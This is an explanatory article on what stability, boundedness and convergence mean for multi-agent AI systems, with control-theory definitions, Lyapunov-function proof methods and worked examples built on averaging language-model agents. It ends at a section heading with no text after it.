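# What it takes to show that a multi-agent AI system is stable: definitions, proofs and evidence

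## What a stability claim is about

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents (programs that choose their own actions) in which each agent's actions affect what the others do next. Examples include trading programs in the same market and language models that discuss a question and revise their answers. In mathematics and engineering, stability concerns whether a system stays within limits or settles down over time, and how it responds when disturbed. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded the theory of stability with his 1892 thesis, and engineers later applied it to aerospace guidance and power grids. People who design ways to coordinate AI agents have adopted its vocabulary, and often write that their system is stable, converges or stays bounded.

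"Stability" can also refer to other properties, such as an agent's tendency to keep its goals when it can rewrite itself, or a program's ability to run for weeks without crashing. A group of agents can have both of these properties and still never settle on an answer.

### Agents that revise a number

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied a very simple group of agents. Each agent was a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 and started with a random number between 0 and 100. The group's task was to reach a common number. In every round, each agent read the others' numbers, wrote a line or two of reasoning and gave a new number. The agents had no instructions on how to reach agreement. Most often they averaged the numbers, and sometimes an agent left its own number out of the average.

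Under that last rule, if three agents start at 20, 50 and 80, the first moves to 65 (the mean of 50 and 80), the second stays at 50 and the third drops to 35. After the next round, they are at 42.5, 50 and 57.5.

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with any future inputs, determines the system's future behavior. Here it is the three agents' numbers. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present one. Here the rule is a map applied once per round, while describing a moving robot would require a differential equation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from one starting point. An *equilibrium* is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. This group has one for every possible number, since three agents that all hold 50, for example, stay at 50. Measuring how close the agents are to agreement also requires a *distance*. This can be the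 gap between the highest and lowest numbers, which goes 60, 30, 15 along the trajectory above.

Each agent's answer influences the others' next answers, which then influence its own answer after that. This is a *feedback loop*. It can shrink differences, as it does here, or amplify them. A *disturbance* is an outside input or error that changes the state without the designer choosing it. For example, in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81. It moved toward 81 itself, and the rest gradually followed.

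With two agents, the same rule makes them swap numbers forever, because the mean of "the others" is just the other agent's number. For example, 20 and 80 become 80 and 20, then 20 and 80 again. Chen and colleagues saw pairs of agents do this. When *n* agents' numbers add up to *S*, an agent at *x* moves to (*S* − *x*)/(*n* − 1), so each round divides the gap between any two agents by *n* − 1. The gap therefore halves each round with three agents but stays the same with two.

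Three numbers make a complete state only because the rule uses nothing else. Language-model agents usually use more information. In the debates of *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's next response depends on the question, its instructions, the other agents' latest responses and its own accumulated dialogue history, so the state has to include the transcript. It may also include things the transcript doesn't show. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) observed agents becoming more confident in the correct answer than any of them had been at the start. Averaging the visible answers can't produce this, so they propose that a hidden belief continues to influence each agent. This explanation predicted new runs well for one of their three models and badly for another, so whether the visible answers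 make a complete state seems to depend on the model.

### Control frameworks

A control framework is a set of rules, supervisors or update laws that someone adds to a group of agents to keep its behaviour within limits. The instruction "move to the average of the others" is a very small example. Common software for running groups of language models relies on turn limits, majority votes and checks for identical answers. None of these guarantees convergence, according to *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026). A turn limit, for instance, would end the exchange between the two agents that swap 20 and 80, but leave them as far apart as before.

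More elaborate frameworks put one controller above another. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model changes targets or constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the physical equipment steady from one millisecond to the next. The designer can then treat the language model's mistakes as disturbances to a controller that already has a stability proof. This works only if someone can bound the size of the mistakes, or at least how often large ones occur. Du and Chan state explicitly that the scheme is a template for designers, not a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

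### Fixed rules, changing rules and what can go wrong

Game theory, the mathematics of interacting decision-makers, mostly studies where a group could settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, argues that this picture is too static for agents that adapt to one another. It treats the group as a dynamical system and distinguishes non-adaptive agents from adaptive ones. Non-adaptive agents choose their actions by fixed rules, though the actions and the environment can change. Adaptive agents' rules also change, under a learning algorithm that has its own settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the rule).

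If the three agents above began to weight one another's numbers by how useful those numbers had been, the weights would become part of the state. The gap halves when the weights are equal and constant, but showing that it also halves with these new weights would require a new proof.

Memory is slightly hard to classify. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, a language model with frozen weights and a growing transcript follows a fixed rule. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks AI agents in control loops on five levels and puts memory on the second, together with the adjustment of parameters. Higher levels cover agents that switch strategies, rearrange their own workflow or revise their goals. The disagreement is mostly about how to describe the system, because once the memory is part of the state, the rule that acts on it can be fixed. The description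 is wrong if it leaves out something that changes, so Eslami and Yu's full state for a single agent includes the physical system, the memory, the parameters, the active strategy, the workflow and the goal. They leave the extension to several agents for future work.

Hammond and colleagues describe several ways in which multi-agent systems misbehave even when they have a good equilibrium. Their best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading algorithms entered a feedback loop. Later studies concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The episode is distinguished by its speed, since the programs acted much faster than the people overseeing them. A temporary halt in trading, a crude control framework, interrupted the feedback loop.

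Cycles can also cause less obvious harm. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is the best strategy. Automated bidders that adapt to one another may never settle on honest bids, and the auction then loses the property its designers chose it for. Hammond and colleagues also describe phase transitions, in which a small change, such as a few new agents or a different learning setting, abruptly alters the behaviour of the whole group. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting states grow until prediction fails. In some mathematical models of learning, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises.

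Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and in February 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Their account is more a reason to ask for proofs of stability than a record of language models running out of control. Groups of AI agents have grown since then. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that about ten thousand agents, working in parallel, had produced a formally verified (computer-checked) proof of finite-time blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

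### The blanks in a stability claim

Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in ecology and judged the general term "stability" to be "so ambiguous as to be useless". They wanted ecologists to name the property they meant, such as staying essentially unchanged or returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance, and to specify six features of the situation: the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the time scale.

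The list is somewhat different for AI agents, because a designer can write down the rule that the agents should follow and add agents at will. A claim that a group is stable is neither true nor false until the person making it answers seven questions.

1. Which state, and which distance? For numbers the gap is an obvious choice. For transcripts nothing is obvious, which is one reason why researchers ask agents for a number or a probability. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, takes as the state each agent's stated probability that some claim is true, and as the distance the gap between the most and the least confident agent.
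2. Which dynamics? A proof covers the rule it assumes, and the agents may follow another. None of the eight small language models that Dhayalkar measured simply averages. The dynamics can also change after the proof. Power engineers published standard definitions of grid stability in 2004, and had to re-examine them from 2016 because new electronic equipment had altered how grids behave, as their task force explains in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*. For a group of agents, a new model version may be enough.
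3. Which starting states? "From any start" is a far stronger claim than "from any start close to agreement".
4. Which disturbances? There may be none, a single push, or an error in every round, and in the last two cases the size matters.
5. Which property? Staying within limits, staying near an equilibrium and converging to it are separate properties with exact definitions.
6. Over what time? A guarantee for the next ten rounds differs from one for all future rounds, and "eventually" can mean very long.
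7. For how many agents? Averaging has already given different answers for two and three. Time and number also interact: when Minegishi and colleagues let agents settle on one of several meaningless labels, going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the exchanges needed for agreement by 14 to 19.

The sentence "the framework keeps the agents stable" can have any of the meanings in the table below. In these examples, the framework is the rule that each agent changes its number to the mean of the others' numbers. The agents follow this rule and can start anywhere from 0 to 100, unless the table gives a start.

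| What the sentence could mean | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors, and for two or more agents, every number stays between 0 and 100 for ever | True | A mean never lies outside the range of the numbers that enter it |
| Without errors, and for two or more agents, the gap shrinks towards zero | False | Two agents that start apart swap numbers for ever |
| Without errors, and for three or more agents, the gap shrinks towards zero | True | Each round divides the gap by at least two |
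| Three agents stand at 50 and one error moves one of them to 80; the group comes back to agreement | True | The gap goes 30, 15, 7.5 and so on |
| After the same error, the group comes back to 50 | False | It settles at 60 |
| Three agents each make an error of up to 1 in every round; the gap falls below 5 within seven rounds and stays there | True | A round halves the gap and adds at most 2 |
| With the same errors, the group's average stays within 10 of where it began | False | Errors that all point upwards raise the average by 1 per round |

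The last two rows concern the same agents, rule and errors, and differ only in the distance. Averaging pulls the agents towards one another but leaves their overall mean unchanged, so the rule does not correct an error that all of them share. Three agents that all start at 50 and each err upwards by 1 every round would reach 100 after fifty rounds, agreeing perfectly throughout. Language models can drift like this. In Dhayalkar's simulations, small shifts in single exchanges added up over the rounds, and groups based on four of the eight models ended in confident agreement on false claims.

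## What "bounded", "stable" and "convergent" mean

In the definitions below, x(t) is the state after t rounds, |x| is the size of a state x, and q is an equilibrium, so |x(t) − q| is the distance from that equilibrium. The same definitions work in continuous time. They apply to deterministic systems, in which the same starting state always leads to the same trajectory. Systems with agents that behave randomly need probabilistic versions.

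### Staying within limits

A system is *bounded*, or Lagrange stable, if for every starting state there is a number M such that

|x(t)| ≤ M for all t ≥ 0.

In words, no trajectory runs off to infinity. M can depend on the start, though, so a group that begins with an error of a thousand may keep an error of a thousand for ever. *Ultimate boundedness* is stricter. It requires one number b, the same for all starts, and for each start a time T such that

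|x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ T.

Trajectories that start further away may take longer, but they all end up in the same region. Ultimate boundedness implies boundedness, since a trajectory passes through only finitely many states before round T.

A rotation shows that the converse fails. Under the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x (the dash means rate of change), a point circles the origin for ever at a constant distance. Every trajectory is bounded, but no single b works for all of them, and only the one that starts at the origin converges. The two agents that swap 20 and 80 behave in much the same way.

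### Staying near and coming back

An equilibrium q is *Lyapunov stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − q| < δ implies |x(t) − q| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a margin δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The centre of the rotation meets this definition with δ = ε.

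Boundedness is a property of all trajectories, while Lyapunov stability concerns only those near one equilibrium, so a system can have either without the other. Under the rule x(t+1) = x(t)³, the equilibrium at 0 is Lyapunov stable because small numbers shrink, but a trajectory that starts at 2 goes to 8, then 512, and keeps growing without limit. A pendulum balanced upright is at an unstable equilibrium, because the slightest push makes it fall, but with friction its speed stays bounded.

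An equilibrium is *attractive* if there is a δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − q| < δ implies x(t) → q as t → ∞.

Trajectories that start close enough converge to q. This is probably what most people mean by "the system converges", but it doesn't limit how far a trajectory can move away from q first. Suppose that a point at angle θ moves round a circle with speed 1 − cos θ. The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the point always moves forward and approaches θ = 0. But a point that starts just past θ = 0 has to go all the way round first. It takes about 200 units of time to reach the opposite side of the circle from 0.01 radians past, and about 2,000 from 0.001 radians. Starting closer delays the excursion but doesn't make it smaller, so no δ works and the equilibrium is not Lyapunov stable. The University of Utah's *M5470 M2 practice*, a set of worked exam problems, uses this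 flow and the rotation to show that neither property implies the other.

The excursion can matter more than the return. A market that loses a trillion dollars and then gets it all back has converged.

Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, define *asymptotic stability* as Lyapunov stability together with attractivity. People often leave out Lyapunov stability. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, proposes training systems for stability first and optimal performance second, but illustrates asymptotic stability only by the condition that the distance from the desired state goes to zero. The point on the circle meets that condition without being Lyapunov stable.

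One inequality can express both halves:

|x(t) − q| ≤ β(|x(0) − q|, t).

Here β(r, t) grows with the starting distance r, is zero when r is zero, and decays to zero as t increases. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys definitions of this kind. The same β must cover all starts near q. If each start may have its own decaying bound, as in the formula Kellett gives for plain asymptotic stability, the circle example again meets the definition.

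Lyapunov stability also makes convergence easier to prove. Tan and Platzer show that a trajectory converges to a stable equilibrium if it comes within every positive distance of that equilibrium at least once. Stability ensures that a trajectory stays near the equilibrium once it gets close enough, so this doesn't need a separate proof.

### How fast, and from where

An equilibrium is *exponentially stable* if there are constants κ ≥ 1 and λ > 1 such that, for starts near it,

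|x(t) − q| ≤ κ · |x(0) − q| / λᵗ.

The distance stays within a bound that starts at κ times the initial distance and shrinks by a fixed proportion each round. If κ is 1,000, the state could still move up to 1,000 times its initial distance away before it comes back, so it is worth asking for the constants.

A system that is only asymptotically stable can converge very slowly. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives the example x(t+1) = x(t)/√(x(t)² + 1). If the state starts at 1, it is 1/√(t+1) after t rounds, so it takes 99 rounds to reach 0.1 and 9,999 to reach 0.01. From the same start, the exponentially stable rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) falls below those levels in 11 and 21 rounds.

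These definitions are *local*, because they cover only starting points within some distance of the equilibrium. A property is *global* if it holds from every starting point. The *basin of attraction* of q is the set of starting points from which trajectories converge to q. For x(t+1) = x(t)³, the basin of 0 is everything strictly between −1 and 1. If a system has more than one equilibrium, none of them can be globally attractive, because a trajectory that starts at another equilibrium stays there. The averaging agents have an equilibrium for every possible number, so they can't converge to one particular number from every starting point.

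When the dynamics change with time, the starting time matters too. Suppose an agent removes half of its error in the first round, a third of the remainder in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, much as a learning rate declines. The error goes to zero no matter when it arises, but halving it takes one round if it arises at the beginning and 1,000 rounds if it arises after round 999. Stability is *uniform* if the bound depends only on how much time has passed since the start, so this agent's stability is not uniform. Kellett reports a result by the mathematician José Luis Massera that stability is always uniform when the dynamics are constant or periodic.

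In a system with infinitely many quantities, each quantity can converge without a single rate of convergence holding for all of them, as Mironchenko and Wirth (2017) point out in *Characterizations of input-to-state stability for infinite-dimensional systems*. For example, suppose agent number k in an endless row removes 1/k of its error each round. Each agent's error dies out, but there is no number of rounds after which every agent has at least halved its error. Any finite group of these agents is exponentially stable, at a rate that gets slower as the group grows.

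### Errors that never stop

So far a disturbance could only be a single push, which amounts to a new starting state. Agents that make an error in every round need a different definition. Take

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), with w(t) anywhere between −1 and 1.

Each round, the state shrinks by a fifth and then an error is added to it. The table shows the state, starting at 100, when the error is always −1, always 0 or always 1. The results for all other sequences of errors fall between the two extremes.

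| Round | Error always −1 | No error | Error always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| 20 | −3.8 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 30 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

To see where the state ends up, write it as the sum of what remains of the start and what remains of each past error:

x(t) = 0.8ᵗx(0) + w(t−1) + 0.8w(t−2) + 0.64w(t−3) + …

The weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to less than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If W is the largest size that the error ever reaches, then

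|x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| + 5W.

With W = 1, the state decays towards the interval from −5 to 5 and never leaves once inside, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. If the error is always 1, a state that starts above 5 gets ever closer to 5 without reaching it. The ultimate bounds are therefore the numbers strictly greater than 5. For example, a state that starts at 100 is certain to be below 6 after 21 rounds.

The factor 5 is the *gain* from the error to the state, so doubling the errors doubles the interval. If the state lost 2% per round instead of 20%, the gain would be 50. If it lost nothing, there would be no finite gain, and a constant error of 1 would raise the state by 1 every round without limit. The overall mean of three averaging agents has no finite gain for this reason, but the gap between the agents has a gain of at most 4.

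The general property is *input-to-state stability*, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. With the target at zero, it requires functions β and γ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(W).

As before, β fades with time, so the effect of the starting state dies out. The function γ limits what remains. It is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance fades to zero, so does the state.

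A system that is globally asymptotically stable without disturbances can still have a state that grows without bound under a constant disturbance. One example is the rule x(t+1) = x − x/(1 + x²) + w, where x is the present state and w is the disturbance. If w is zero, every trajectory converges to zero. But the correction x/(1 + x²) never exceeds 0.5, and it is tiny when x is far from zero. A constant disturbance of 0.6 therefore raises the state by at least 0.1 every round, from any start. A group of agents that corrects small disagreements well and large ones weakly could plausibly fail in this way, and tests without disturbances would never reveal it.

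*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) also defines a version of stability that doesn't mention the state. A system is *finite-gain stable* if the size of its output up to any time is at most a fixed multiple of the size of its input up to then, plus a constant. This definition could suit language-model agents, whose full state is hard to list, though someone still has to establish the multiple.

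*Practical stability* is a weaker promise for systems that get near their target but not all the way. In one common form it requires a fixed number c such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + c.

Suppose an agent multiplies its number by 0.8 each round and rounds the result to a whole number. Starting from 100, it goes to 80, 64, 51 and eventually 3, then stays at 2 because 1.6 rounds back up to 2. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.5 each round, so with the gain of 5, the residue c can be as large as 2.5. If the agent rounds to one decimal place instead, it gets stuck at 0.2. Some definitions of practical stability require that the designer can make c as small as desired by changing a setting like this. Without that requirement, the usefulness of a stability result depends on how large c is.

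### Agreement on a moving answer

Designers of multi-agent systems often want the agents to agree and don't mind on what. The target is then a set A of states, such as all states in which the agents hold the same number. The definitions carry over if the distance from a point becomes the distance from the set, meaning the distance to its nearest member. Asymptotic stability of A, for example, requires

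dist(x(t), A) ≤ β(dist(x(0), A), t).

When three agents average their values, the set of states in which they agree is exponentially stable, because the gap between them halves each round. The state in which all three hold 50 is Lyapunov stable, because averaging never takes any agent further from 50 than the furthest agent already was. That state isn't attractive, because an error can leave the group in agreement on 60.

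*Incremental stability* compares any two trajectories x and y of the same system:

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t).

The effect of the system's starting state fades over time. Tran and colleagues show that, when the dynamics are smooth, trajectories from different starting states approach each other exponentially if and only if the system is contracting in a suitable measure of distance. Contraction is also one of the main ways to prove stability.

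Neither property prevents the agents' answer from drifting. In another example from Tran and colleagues, the rule in round t is x(t+1) = x(t)/2 − t/2 − 1. If two agents follow it, one starting from 0 and the other from 100, they are less than 0.1 apart after ten rounds. Both are then near −10 and keep falling by about 1 per round forever. The system is incrementally stable and the set of states in which the agents agree is exponentially stable, but the state is unbounded.

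Convergence to one point doesn't imply incremental stability either. In an example from Tran and colleagues, each round halves the state's distance from the target and rotates the state around the target by an angle, in radians, equal to the old distance. Every trajectory converges exponentially to the target. Yet two states in the same direction from the target, at distances 100 and 100 + π, land on opposite sides of it after one round, and the gap between them grows from about 3 to about 102. The gap eventually closes, but its starting size doesn't limit how wide it gets first.

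The table below lists the implications that do hold. Tran and colleagues prove the two about closed regions, for rules that satisfy a mild smoothness condition.

| A system with | also has | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential stability | Asymptotic stability | The exponential bound is one possible β |
| Global asymptotic stability | Ultimate boundedness, with a bound as close to the target as desired | Every trajectory eventually stays within any given distance |
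| Input-to-state stability | Global asymptotic stability without disturbances, and ultimate boundedness when they have a maximum size | The first term fades and γ(W) remains |
| Global incremental stability and an equilibrium | Global asymptotic stability of that equilibrium | One of the two trajectories can be the equilibrium |
| Global incremental stability and a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves | One bounded trajectory that all others approach | The region rules out endless drift |
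| Asymptotic stability throughout a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves | Incremental stability in that region | The region limits how far apart two trajectories can get |

Most of these differences disappear in linear systems. For a rule like x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), attractivity implies exponential, global and incremental stability, so someone used to linear examples can use the terms interchangeably and never get a wrong answer. There is no reason to expect these implications to hold for language models.

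### When boundedness is an empty claim

A proof that a group of agents stays bounded can be correct yet contain no information about the agents. If the state is a list of probabilities, each one lies between 0 and 1 whatever the agents do. Dhayalkar's gap in confidence, for example, could not exceed 1 even if the agents answered at random.

Clipping can keep a system bounded without making it stable. Suppose a score doubles each round and the software clips it at 100. Starting from 1, the score goes to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 100. The system is bounded, and even ultimately bounded, but its equilibrium at 0 is unstable because any positive error, however small, grows until the score reaches 100.

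A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill it. Because this number is finite, if the next window depends only on the present one, the group of agents must eventually repeat a state and then cycle. This theorem about long-run behaviour is useless in practice, because the first repetition may come long after the agents have stopped running.

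One check is whether a bound would still hold with random number generators in place of the agents. If it would, the bound comes from the format of the data. A bound is informative when it is tighter than the limit the format imposes, or when the quantity has no built-in limit, such as the money agents spend, the number of messages waiting in a queue or the number of helper agents they start. Spending can grow without limit even when the context window is bounded. The other definitions need the same check. For example, practical stability with c = 1 is uninformative for a probability, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

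A built-in limit can still be useful as a premise. Two of the implications above require a closed, bounded region, and probabilities meet that requirement because they always lie between 0 and 1. If agents state probabilities, those values can at worst drift to 0 or 1, not to infinity.

### Stable around a wrong answer

None of these properties implies that the limit is correct, safe or what anyone wanted. Under the rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2a, the state converges exponentially to a from any starting point. The proof is the same for every a, because the distance from a shrinks by a fifth each round. If the right answer is 40 and a is 70, the group converges to 70 and every guarantee in this section still holds. Because the limit is stable, resetting the state to 40 doesn't correct the error. The state moves to 46, then 50.8, and back towards 70.

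A model of public opinion from the University of Utah's problem set has the same feature. A fixed share of the population believes opinion A and never changes its mind, while everyone else starts with opinion B. People meet at random. A listener who hears A moves one step toward it, from B to undecided or from undecided to A, and hearing B has the reverse effect. If the committed share is 10%, the process settles with about 76% of the population still holding B. The state in which everyone holds A is also locally asymptotically stable, but the population never reaches it from this start. Above roughly 13%, the first equilibrium vanishes and universal belief in A becomes globally stable, whether or not A is true.

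### Flint's optimizing systems

AI alignment researchers have used similar ideas to define optimization. In the essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a *target configuration set* from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way. The definition applies to a whole physical system, such as builders together with their materials, and doesn't require identifying which part does the optimizing.

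Flint's examples fit the formal notions fairly well. A capped bottle keeps its water inside but doesn't bring back water that is already outside, so it has boundedness without attraction and doesn't count. A satellite doesn't count either, because when pushed it moves to a different orbit and doesn't tend to return, much like the point in the rotation. A program that searches for the square root of two does count, because if someone overwrites its current estimate during the run, the following steps correct it.

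The closest formal notion to Flint's definition of an optimizing system is attractivity of a set, together with its basin. Recovery from a single push adds nothing if the push leaves the state inside the basin, since the pushed state is just another starting point. Recovery from repeated pushes is closer to input-to-state stability, but Flint's definition doesn't specify the pushes' size or frequency. The definition also doesn't require Lyapunov stability. The point on the circle returns to its target after any single push, passing through the opposite side if it was pushed forwards. But a small forward push each time it nears the target would keep it circling forever, so whether it is an optimizing system depends on which perturbations count.

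The square-root program can have a smaller basin than Flint suggests, which is every number the computer can represent. One function he proposes that it minimise is (x² − 2)². Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate downhill in proportion to the slope, does not reach the square root of two from every starting point on this function. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges to minus the square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate stays there. With a step size of 0.01, an estimate of 10 jumps to about −29, then to about 964, and diverges. The square root of two is therefore locally but not globally asymptotically stable.

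Flint offers ways to grade optimizing systems, such as how many kinds of perturbation they withstand and how large these can be. But the definition doesn't specify how to measure distance from the target set, how quickly the system must approach it, how much smaller than the basin it has to be, or who chooses it. The essay *Defining optimization* lists two difficulties with definitions of this kind. Very simple systems with an attractor qualify, though few people would call them optimizers, and someone can declare the endpoint of any trajectory to have been the target all along. The essay calls the second difficulty minor but says a good definition should deal with it. Researchers making a stability claim can avoid it fairly easily by naming the target set before the run.

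## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions and contraction

A definition of stability covers every starting state near the target and every future round, so no finite number of runs can establish it. Lyapunov's *direct method* makes a proof possible by checking a condition on a single round. The method is to find a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and then show that no round can raise it. Kellett points out that this works without solving the dynamics, and that the hard part is finding V. Such a function is a *certificate*, meaning that other people can check its conditions and that those conditions imply a stability property.

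### The direct method

Put the target at 0 and write the rule as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), with f(0) = 0. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, define a *Lyapunov function* as a continuous function V with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x.

If f is also continuous, the target is Lyapunov stable. If V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x except 0, the target is asymptotically stable. If the conditions hold only in a region around the target, the result is local.

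To prove stability, take any tolerance ε. Because f is continuous, there is a smaller distance r such that a state within r of the target is still within ε after one round. Let m be the lowest value of V on the shell of states between r and ε from the target, which is positive because V is continuous and positive there. Suppose the system starts within r of the target, at a state where V is below m. After one round, the state is within ε and V is still below m, so the state can't be in the shell and must be within r again. The same argument applies to every later round. Because V is close to zero near the target, every state within some distance δ of the target meets both starting conditions.

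Bof and colleagues' proof leaves out the distance r, so it doesn't rule out a single step that jumps over the shell. No trajectory can do that in continuous time, and the continuity of f prevents it in discrete time. Each row of the table drops one condition and keeps the others.

| Condition dropped | Rule and function | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| V is positive away from the target | x halves and y doubles each round; V = x² | V never rises, but y grows without limit |
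| V is continuous | x doubles each round; V = 1/x², with V(0) = 0 | V drops to a quarter each round as the state runs away |
| f is continuous | x becomes 1/x, and 0 stays at 0; V = x²/(1 + x⁴) | V doesn't change, but 0.01 jumps to 100 |

Some groups of agents follow discontinuous rules, for instance when an agent changes its behaviour at a threshold. Doll and Shames prove a version of the stability theorem that doesn't require f to be continuous, so it covers these groups. It does require a *sublevel set* of V, the set of states where V is at most some positive number, to be compact. When a state is a finite list of numbers, compact means closed and bounded. In the last row of the table, every sublevel set contains all sufficiently large numbers, so none is compact.

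In continuous time the condition concerns the rate of change of V, which for a state (x, y) is

V′ = (∂V/∂x)·x′ + (∂V/∂y)·y′ ≤ 0.

For the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x and V = x² + y², the derivative of V along trajectories is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the origin is Lyapunov stable. This calculation requires V to be differentiable, but in discrete time V only has to be continuous, as *Lyapunov functions for Morse-Smale synchronisation diffeomorphisms* (2025) notes.

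A proof in continuous time doesn't automatically cover agents that act in rounds. Under x′ = −x, the function V = x² falls whenever x ≠ 0. But a program that follows this equation in steps of size 3 replaces x with x − 3x = −2x, so V quadruples at each step. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, report that a contracting differential equation remains contracting when it is computed in small enough steps, so a proof that covers rounds has to include a limit on the step size.

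### From local to global

Even a function that falls at every state except the target may prove only a local result. Consider

x′ = −x + x²y, y′ = −y, with V = x²/(1 + x²) + y².

Since 2x³y is at most x² + x⁴y², the rate of change satisfies

V′ = (−2x² + 2x³y)/(1 + x²)² − 2y² ≤ −x²/(1 + x²)² − y²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Yet from the start (3, 1), x becomes infinite after about 0.55 units of time, while V falls from 1.9 towards 1.33. The trouble is that x²/(1 + x²) never reaches 1, however large x is, so the state can run away without paying for it in V.

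The missing condition is *radial unboundedness*, which means that V goes to infinity whenever |x| does. Every sublevel set is then bounded, and strict decrease everywhere gives global asymptotic stability. The function above still has bounded sublevel sets for values below 1, so every trajectory that starts with V < 1 converges, and those starting points are guaranteed to lie in the basin of attraction.

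### When V stops falling

Strict decrease is enough for convergence when f is continuous and doesn't change with time, but non-strict decrease isn't, as the rotation shows. Along a trajectory that stays in a bounded region, V falls towards some limit. If that limit were positive, the state would remain in a compact region away from the target, where the drop V(x) − V(f(x)) would have a positive minimum. V would then lose at least that much every round until it became negative, which is impossible.

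This argument breaks down if the rule jumps. Suppose an agent moves any number above 1 halfway towards 1 and halves every other number. V = x² falls every round, but a start at 2 goes to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and ends up approaching 1. It also breaks down if the rule changes with time. Under

x(t+1) = (1 − 1/(t+2)²)·x(t),

The function V = x² again falls every round, but the state approaches half its starting value. An agent whose learning rate declines too quickly can get stuck like this. For rules that change with time, the theorem Kellett gives therefore requires V to fall at a rate that depends only on the distance from the target.

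Letting V depend on time sometimes makes a proof possible. Suppose an agent removes half of its error, then a third of what remains, then a quarter, and so on. If x(t) is the error, V = (t+1)·|x(t)| stays constant. Because t+1 grows without limit, the error must go to zero. This proves convergence but not uniform convergence, which the agent doesn't have.

The natural choice of V often stops falling momentarily. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction doesn't fall at the instant when the pendulum is at rest at the top of its swing. *LaSalle's invariance principle* covers such cases. It applies to a compact region that no trajectory leaves and in which V never rises. Let E be the set of states in the region where V stays the same for a round, and let M be the largest invariant part of E, meaning the largest part in which trajectories can remain forever. Then every trajectory in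 the region approaches M.

For example, let one agent copy the other's number while the other takes half of the first's:

x(t+1) = y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5x(t).

With V = x² + y², one round changes V by −0.75x². V doesn't change in a round that starts at (0, y), but the state moves to (y, 0), and V falls in the next round unless y is zero. The only trajectory that stays in E is therefore the one at the origin, and since V is radially unbounded, the origin is globally asymptotically stable. If the second agent copied the whole number instead of half, the two would swap numbers forever. V would never change, so M would be the whole region and the principle wouldn't narrow down where trajectories go.

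LaSalle's principle doesn't need V to be positive, and M can contain many equilibria, so the principle suits agents that may agree on any value. But it gives no convergence rate and applies only to rules that don't change with time. Bof and colleagues also note that a trajectory can approach a set without converging to any single point in it.

### Converse theorems

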